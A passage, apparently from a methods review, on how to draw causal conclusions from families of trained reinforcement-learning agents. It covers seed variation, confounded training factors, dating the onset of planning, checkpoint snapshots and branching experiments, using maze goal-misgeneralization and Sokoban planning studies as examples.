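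A more informative check estimated λ using only levels with the cheese in the corner, where phases 2b and 3 both have zero regret. The estimate still often jumped or changed trend when the agent began to seek cheese outside the corner. If this result holds up, researchers might be able to detect a change of goal without testing the agent on levels where the goals conflict. However, these estimates were much noisier, both within and between seeds.

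### The price of repetition

Repeated runs have settled some things that the earlier families could not. The pull of the corner at small α is not an accident of one seed, and changing the share of distinguishing levels changes what agents pursue. The preference for colour over shape turned out to depend partly on which channel each network happened to use. Researchers got these answers by making the games smaller:

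| Agents | Playing area | Runs per condition | Computing time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fifteen cheese-region agents | 3×3 to 25×25, one route between any two squares | One released agent | About 30 hours |
| *Colour versus shape goal misgeneralization in reinforcement learning* | 5×5, no dead ends | 100 or 512 | About 40 minutes |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues, Cheese in the Corner | 13×13, scattered walls | 8 | 40 to 80 minutes |
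| Elliott and colleagues | 11×11, no inner walls | 14 to 25 | About 3 hours |

The times are only a rough guide because they come from different processors, and they exclude analysis. Estimating λ took about five hours per checkpoint, so analyzing 18 checkpoints from each of 25 agents would take over 2,000 hours, several times as long as training all the agents in the study took.

The colour study kept the 64×64 picture and the 2022 network design. The agents in the open grid have the same 15 convolutional layers but receive a small grid of symbols. Judging by the layer sizes, their network has about 200,000 parameters, compared with 3.5 million for each of the fifteen maze agents. They also don't have to recognise cheese in a picture. The difficulty of doing so may have been a good part of why the corner was easier to learn in the original game.

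Removing the walls also removed the decision square. In an open grid, the mouse can move towards both the corner and the cheese for much of the way, and a single wrong turn does not make it miss the reward. Stages that recur in an open grid may not recur in a maze with dead ends. Repeating the original family with eight runs for each of the fifteen region sizes would take a lot of compute but is feasible. It would need about 3,600 hours at the 2022 speed, three times the 1,200 hours that Abdel Sadek and colleagues spent on their main experiments.

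## Which causal claims the agent families support, and which confounds remain

With several runs under each condition, researchers can estimate what a training factor does on average. Let Y(a, s) be an agent's score on a fixed test after training with the factor set to a and the seed set to s. The effect of setting the factor to a instead of b is

effect = (average of Y(a, s) over all seeds) − (average of Y(b, s) over all seeds)

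In the maze, Y could be the share of test mazes in which the mouse reaches the cheese, and a and b could be two sizes of cheese region. Nobody can train an agent with every seed, so researchers train a sample under each setting and subtract one group's average Y from the other's. They choose the setting themselves and draw the seeds at random, so the two groups differ systematically only in the setting and whatever follows from it. Agents trained by different laboratories may also differ systematically in other ways.

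The effect describes a training recipe, not any particular agent, so researchers also need to look at each run separately.

### A hypothetical comparison of two region sizes

Suppose researchers want to compare n = 5 with n = 10, and that agents trained with the same recipe differ in how often they reach the cheese, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Both the experiment and that figure are invented. With ten runs for each region size, the standard error of the difference is

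√(0.10²/10 + 0.10²/10) ≈ 0.045

A 95 per cent confidence interval then extends about 0.09 on either side of the estimate. A measured difference of 0.15 would be convincing, but one of 0.05 could easily be due to chance.

Now suppose the researchers train one agent and test it on 5,000 mazes. If it reaches the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them, like the n = 5 agent that Mini and colleagues tested, the standard error of its score is

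√(0.714 × 0.286 / 5,000) ≈ 0.006

This describes only how precisely the test measures that one agent. If the standard deviation between training runs is 0.10, two agents trained with the *same* region size would differ by at least 0.05 about 72 per cent of the time. A gap of 0.05 between single agents of different region sizes could therefore easily come from variation between runs, even though the standard error of the difference, calculated from this test, would be only about 0.009.

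With ten runs per region size, testing each agent on 500 mazes instead of 5,000 raises the standard error only from 0.045 to 0.046. The researchers would need about 16 runs per region size, or 960 hours at the 2022 training speed, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 0.10. Detecting a true difference of 0.05 with the same probability would take about 63 runs per size, or nearly 3,800 hours.

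### The evidence each claim needs

Studies of these agents make claims about training factors, about representations inside a network, and about how those representations came to matter. Each needs a different experiment:

| Claim | What researchers must vary | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| A training factor changed the behaviour | The factor, with several runs per setting | Good for the share of levels that separate cheese from corner; a trend only for region size; unresolved for internal ticks |
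| A representation drives the behaviour of one checkpoint | The activations of that checkpoint, with control edits | Good for the n = 5 maze agent and for finished Sokoban agents |
| The representation's appearance caused the behaviour to begin | Whether or when the representation forms during training | The two appear over the same period of training |

The second claim is about one network, so testing that network is enough. A large test set helps because the uncertainty comes from the choice of mazes or levels. Bush and colleagues' edit with probe vectors and Mini and colleagues' swap of cheese channels both meet the requirement, and both studies include control edits. But neither experiment shows that a second agent trained with the same recipe would represent its plan or the cheese's location in the same way.

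The third claim is the hardest to establish. Two changes that appear together may both result from a general improvement in play, and even if one appears first, it may not have caused the other to begin. A plan could form early but have no effect until the part of the network that turns plans into moves develops. The plan would then be necessary for the behaviour, but the later development of that part would explain when the behaviour began.

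Edits at early checkpoints could separate some of these possibilities. Researchers could erase the plan at checkpoints just after the onset and see whether the benefit from thinking steps disappears. They could also write a correct plan into checkpoints just before the onset. If those checkpoints then solved levels they would otherwise fail, only the plan would have been missing. Bush and colleagues made this second kind of edit, but in the finished agent, where the edits took the place of thinking steps on the corridor levels.

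Researchers could test this directly by adding a penalty during training whenever a probe can read future box directions from the network, then checking whether the planning effect appears later than it does without the penalty. The network might still store the plan in a form that a linear probe can't read, so they would need to check with stronger probes. The penalty might also slow all learning, so they would need a control run with an equally strong penalty on an irrelevant concept. Neither group that studied the Sokoban checkpoints ran this test.

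### Factors that change several things at once

The formal comparison measures the combined effect of everything that changes with the factor. In the 2022 family, a larger cheese region also shortens the mouse's walk and makes the cheese harder to find, so the comparison cannot show which of these changes caused the effect.

The usual remedy is to vary the parts separately. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did this in their version of the maze by drawing each training level from a mixture:

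training levels = (1 − α) × (cheese in the corner) + α × (cheese anywhere in the c×c squares around the corner)

Here α controls how often the cheese may be outside the corner, and c controls how far away it can be. At c = 1 every level has the cheese in the corner, and at c = 13 the cheese can be anywhere in the maze. The 2022 design has no counterpart to α. Once n is 3 or more, nearly every level in a large maze has the cheese outside the exact corner, so the design can vary only how far away it can be.

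Even this separation is not quite complete, because the c×c region includes the corner. If the cheese is equally likely to be on any square of the region, the share of levels with cheese outside the corner is α(1 − 1/c²), ignoring walls. That is 0.75α at c = 2, 0.89α at c = 3 and 0.99α at c = 13, so most of the imbalance is at the smallest sizes. With standard training, agents did badly on freely placed cheese at every c, so the imbalance cannot have made wider regions look beneficial. It would matter more for the regret-based methods, which in some cases did learn to seek the cheese when training placed it only in restricted regions.

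The Sokoban agents have a similar problem because adding layers also adds parameters. No experiment can separate the effect of extra ticks from the effect of extra computation, because each tick runs the layers again. Researchers can only test whether the same amount of computation helps as much in another form, such as extra environment steps.

### Skill and goals

Agents trained with different factors often differ in skill as well as in what they pursue. Let c now stand for the probability that a mouse reaches the place it is heading for, and g for the probability that it heads for the cheese rather than the corner. The share of mazes in which it reaches the cheese is then c × g, and quite different agents can get the same score. These numbers are invented:

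| | Skill, c | Preference for cheese, g | Reaches cheese | Reaches corner | Reaches neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.80 | 0.90 | 72% | 8% | 20% |
| Agent B | 0.96 | 0.75 | 72% | 24% | 4% |

Recording arrivals at both the corner and the cheese solves the problem in this simple model. The two arrival rates add up to c, and the cheese's share of that total is g. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* uses this kind of record, counting how often an agent reaches one object first, the other first, or neither within 200 steps.

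The model assumes that the mouse is equally good at reaching both places. This is unlikely in the original maze, because the corner is always in the same direction from the start, while the cheese may be at the end of any branch. The mouse also sometimes stops short of the corner, so researchers would have to count arrivals in a region around it. Testing skill separately would help, for instance on mazes where the cheese lies on the route to the corner and both goals require the same moves.

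Comparing only agents of equal skill can introduce a new bias. If one training recipe usually produces better players, matching selects its unusually weak runs and the other recipe's unusually strong ones. Whatever made those runs unusual may also have affected their goals. A matched comparison is therefore a useful supplement to the comparison of all runs, but not a replacement for it.

### Measurements fitted to one agent

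Mini and colleagues chose three distances because they reliably predicted the n = 5 agent's choices, then used the same three for the other agents. If the n = 12 agent responds to something else, this regression won't detect it. The test mazes also suit the n = 5 agent better than the rest. The team discarded mazes with cheese in the top-right 5×5 squares so that this agent would always face unfamiliar cheese positions, but the same filter removes some unfamiliar positions for the n = 3 agent and leaves many familiar ones for the n = 15 agent.

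Researchers could improve this procedure by choosing the predictors separately for each agent on half of its mazes and testing them on the other half. They could then apply each agent's regression to every other agent. If the regression fitted to the n = 5 agent predicted the n = 12 agent's choices as well as the n = 12 agent's own regression did, the two agents would probably be responding to the same features.

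In the n = 5 network, activation edits used a value of +5.5 for one cheese-tracking channel, +2.3 for seven, and +1.0 for all eleven. The right strength evidently depends on how many channels an edit covers, and it may also differ between networks. An edit copied from the n = 5 agent could therefore fail in the n = 12 agent just because it is too weak or too strong. Researchers would have to try a range of strengths in every agent, along with random edits of the same size.

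Bush and colleagues avoided this problem in their checkpoint study by training new probes for every checkpoint. That makes the scores depend on each checkpoint's own behaviour, but it also allows for changes in how the network stores its plan. Applying the final agent's probes to every checkpoint as well would help show whether such changes occurred. If those probes already worked at 20 million steps, the network would have stored its plan in much the same way since then, whereas if only the new probes worked, the plan would have existed in a different form.

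The amount of probe training data can also affect the comparison. The researchers took the lower probe scores at 50 million steps as a sign that the representation kept improving after that point, but the checkpoint probes were trained on 1,000 episodes, a third as many as the finished agent's probes. Retraining the finished agent's probes on 1,000 episodes would show how much the smaller training set lowers the scores.

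### Tests that vary only one thing

A measurement that suits every agent can still mislead if the test levels differ from the training levels in only one respect. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, presented at the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, gives an example. Its networks learn from correct solutions rather than by reinforcement learning, and they colour in the route from start to finish instead of moving through the maze.

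The study examines two trained networks of equal size. DT-Net applies the same layers repeatedly for a chosen number of iterations. PI-Net is an implicit network, which computes its answer from the state that repeated processing settles into. Both had trained only on 9×9 mazes with no loops and exactly one open neighbour next to the starting square.

DT-Net seemed to have learned a general method when only the size of the maze varied. With 3,000 iterations, it solved all 100 test mazes at every size up to 99×99. But when the starting square could have more than one open neighbour, DT-Net's accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100 to 72 per cent and PI-Net's from 100 to 94, and more iterations did not fix the failures. The share of failures stayed roughly the same as the mazes grew, so even a thorough test of size alone would not have found the problem.

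Loops caused a much larger drop in accuracy. Dead-end filling cannot remove a loop, because no square on a loop is a dead end, and DT-Net left loops in its answers too. Across 143,000 mazes of different sizes and with different numbers of loops, its output matched that of dead-end filling 98.8 per cent of the time, including many cases where both were wrong. This is good evidence of how the network behaves on mazes with the usual kind of start. But the network failed on some loop-free mazes with several openings at the start, which dead-end filling would have solved, so it has learned only an approximation of dead-end filling.

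The researchers also trained new networks on 9×9 mazes with different numbers of loops, producing a small family in which one factor varies. Even a few loops in training greatly improved accuracy across all the tests that varied the number of loops, but networks trained with more loops were worse at solving larger mazes. The measured effect of loops in training therefore depends on whether the tests vary loops or maze size, and a study that varied only one would miss either the benefit or the harm.

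The same study casts doubt on the idea, from earlier work, that extra iterations help because a network's internal state settles. PI-Net settled in every maze the researchers examined, yet it made mistakes on larger mazes. DT-Net usually ended up switching between two states, including in 98 of 100 mazes of size 59×59, and still gave correct answers, so settling is not necessary for success, though it may help some networks.

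This is a reason to test the game-playing agents on more than cheese position or thinking time. The original mazes never contain loops, so the standard tests don't show whether the n = 5 agent would still find the cheese when two routes lead to it. A planning process should help with more than one kind of difficulty, so in Sokoban researchers could independently vary the number of boxes, the length of corridors and the number of tempting wrong pushes, and see whether thinking steps help with all of them.

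### Dating an onset

An onset is the first checkpoint at which some measurement m reaches a threshold h:

onset = the smallest t for which m(t) ≥ h

The spacing of the checkpoints limits how precisely an onset can be dated. If researchers save one every million steps, the true crossing can be up to a million steps before the recorded onset, and on average it will be about half a million steps before. This error is small compared with a run of 250 million steps, but it can obscure which of two measurements rose first if they rose within a million steps of each other.

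The threshold usually matters more. Raising it by a small amount d delays the onset by roughly d divided by the slope of the curve. If a probe's F1 score rises by 0.01 per million steps, moving the threshold from 0.70 to 0.75 moves the onset by five million steps. On a steep curve, the same change would barely move the onset. The agents that Elliott and colleagues trained plateau and then change quickly, so their transitions are easier to date than a slow improvement would be.

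Using different thresholds for two measures can create a false order of events. Suppose a probe score and the benefit from thinking steps both rise in a straight line and level off at 40 million steps. If researchers date the probe score from half its final rise and the benefit from a tenth, the benefit will seem to begin 16 million steps earlier. Using the same fraction for both removes this error, and repeating the analysis with several fractions would show whether the order depends on the fraction chosen.

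Noise tends to make onsets look too early, because researchers date an onset to the first checkpoint that passes a threshold, and each checkpoint they test is another chance to pass by luck. Suppose thinking steps turn failure into success on 2 per cent of levels at every checkpoint, the threshold is 3 per cent, and each test uses 1,000 new levels. Each checkpoint then has about a 2 per cent chance of passing by luck, and the chance that at least one of ten passes is nearly 20 per cent. Requiring two successive checkpoints to pass reduces the chance of a false onset over the ten to less than 1 per cent. Testing on the same levels each time would make the curve smoother, but an unusual set of levels could then shift the whole curve.

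With several runs, researchers should date the onset in each run before combining the results. Averaging the curves first can turn sudden changes at different times into a gradual rise that no agent went through. Some runs may never reach the threshold, and leaving them out would make the average onset too early. It is safer to count their onsets as later than the end of training and take the median across all runs. For example, the two runs in which Elliott and colleagues did not detect every phase would barely affect the median of 25 runs.

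### Snapshots and agents trained for less time

A snapshot taken 50 million steps into a 250-million-step run differs from an agent trained for only 50 million steps because the learning rate follows a different path. Bush and colleagues lowered the learning rate linearly from 0.0004 to zero over the full run, so it was still 0.00032 at 50 million steps. An agent trained for 50 million steps under the same rule would have finished with a learning rate of zero.

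The two agents would have seen the same amount of play but learned from it differently. Summed over the first 50 million steps, the longer run's learning rate is 1.8 times the shorter run's. But the shorter run ends with a long period of small updates, during which the weights can settle, while the longer run's snapshot is taken when updates are still large. The snapshot might play better because its weights have changed more, or worse because they have not settled.

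A checkpoint shows the network at that point in the longer run. To find out what 50 million steps of training can produce, researchers would need to train agents for that long with a complete learning-rate schedule. Alternatively, they could continue training briefly from each saved checkpoint while lowering the learning rate to zero. This would take less compute, but they would have to count the extra steps.

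Comparing snapshots from different groups is harder still. The table compares the checkpoint run of Bush and colleagues with FAR AI's DRC(3,3) runs after 50 million steps, assuming that a batch of 16 in the shorter run meant 16 sequences of 20 steps:

| After 50 million steps | 250-million-step run | Two-billion-step run |
|---|---|---|
| Steps used for each update | 320 | 5,120 |
| Updates so far | About 156,000 | About 9,800 |
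| Share of training completed | 20% | 2.5% |
| Learning rate compared with the start | 80% | 98% |

FAR AI found a strong planning effect by 70 million steps, or about 13,700 updates. The other run reached that many updates after 4.4 million steps. The two studies roughly agree on the onset when it is measured in steps of play, but they may not when it is measured in updates or the share of training completed. Updates are not a neutral unit either, because an update based on more steps is less noisy. Studies that report an onset should give the steps, the updates and the share of training completed.

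Researchers also have to decide which checkpoint represents a run. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) measured how much this choice matters when training language models on mathematics and programming. It compared methods both at a fixed amount of training and at the best checkpoint for each benchmark. Choosing the best checkpoint raised average scores by 1.98 points for the baseline methods and 1.71 for the new ones. The main results held under every selection rule, but several differences of less than a point reversed.

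Picking the best of several seeds has the same effect. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of five runs will on average be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. In the hypothetical maze experiment, that would add nearly 0.12 to the cheese-reaching rate, more than many of the differences researchers would want to detect. Researchers can avoid both problems by choosing the checkpoint before looking at the test results and reporting all the seeds.

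### Branching from a checkpoint

Branching combines the advantages of checkpoints and separate runs. Researchers make two copies of a saved agent, change one thing in the training of one copy, and continue training both. The copies start with the same weights and history, so these can't explain a later difference between them. Chance still affects training after the split, so each branch needs several repetitions.

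The unchanged copy is essential because restarting can itself affect training. Bush and colleagues, for example, trained with Adam, an optimiser that keeps running averages of past updates. If researchers save only the weights, a restarted run begins without those averages. Restarting both copies in the same way keeps researchers from mistaking the effect of the restart for an effect of the change.

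Branching can also make a comparison more precise. In the hypothetical experiment, suppose that the standard deviation of 0.10 combines 0.08 from events before the split with 0.06 from events after it (0.08² + 0.06² = 0.10²). With a pair of branches from each of ten starting runs, the standard error of the average difference is

√(2 × 0.06² / 10) ≈ 0.027

compared with 0.045 for separately trained agents. This assumes that the change has the same effect on every starting run. If it doesn't, the standard error will be larger. Ten branches from a single starting run would be cheaper, but they would reveal the effect only for agents with that history.

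*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* reports a large branching experiment. The researchers first trained 12 agents in 8×8 mazes, each to reach an object with one of three colours and one of four shapes. They then trained eight copies of each agent, each on a different red or black object, which produced 96 two-stage agents. Each stage lasted three million steps. The researchers tested the two-stage agents on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair.

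Earlier goals had lasting effects on what agents preferred. After the second stage, agents were still attracted to the colour and shape of their first object, even if the second object had neither. When the two objects shared a feature, agents valued that feature more and the new feature less than they otherwise would have. Reversing the order of two such objects could substantially change an agent's preferences.

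The researchers explain these patterns with a small mathematical model. In a simplified form of it, every colour and shape has a value, and an object's value v is the sum of its two features. Training on an object raises both features equally until the object reaches a fixed value L, so each rises by

(L − v) / 2

Suppose L is 4 and all values start at zero. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 2 each. A red ring is then already worth 2, so training on it adds only 1 to red and 1 to ring:

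| Training order | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red ring only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The first goal's shape keeps its value, the shared colour gains value, and the new shape gains less than it would have by itself. In the full model, some features can also be learned faster than others, and training on one feature can affect the value of another. When the researchers fitted this model only to one-stage agents, it still predicted the preferences of two-stage agents well. A version that ignored the first stage did worse, but one that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, so order seems to explain only a small part of the differences between agents.

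The eight copies of one agent share a training history, so differences among them must come from the second goal or from chance. Showing that the first goal matters requires comparing copies of different agents, and each agent had its own random seed, which could also explain the differences. The researchers trained each agent only once and argue that the many combinations of goals partly make up for this. That argument is reasonable for a pattern that recurs across many colours and shapes, but not for a surprising preference in one agent.

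Two-stage agents have also trained for twice as long as one-stage agents, so a difference between the groups could come from the new goal or from the extra training. Eight of the 12 original agents had a red or black goal, and one copy of each continued training on the same object. Those eight copies can partly control for the effect of longer training.

A similar experiment could show whether early corner-seeking affects what a maze agent later pursues. Researchers could train a mouse with the cheese always in the corner, save checkpoints, and continue training from each one with the cheese placed freely. If the later checkpoints still favoured the corner after the same amount of new training as the earlier ones, the early habit would have had a lasting effect. An agent trained on freely placed cheese from the start would be a baseline.

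Researchers could also use branching to test Elliott and colleagues' theory that corner-seeking persists until its higher regret outweighs its simplicity. They could copy an agent in the corner-seeking phase and train one copy on a larger share of levels with randomly placed cheese. This would raise the regret of ignoring distant cheese, but both copies would start with the same network. If the theory is right, that copy should leave the corner-seeking phase sooner than the copy trained on the original mix of levels.
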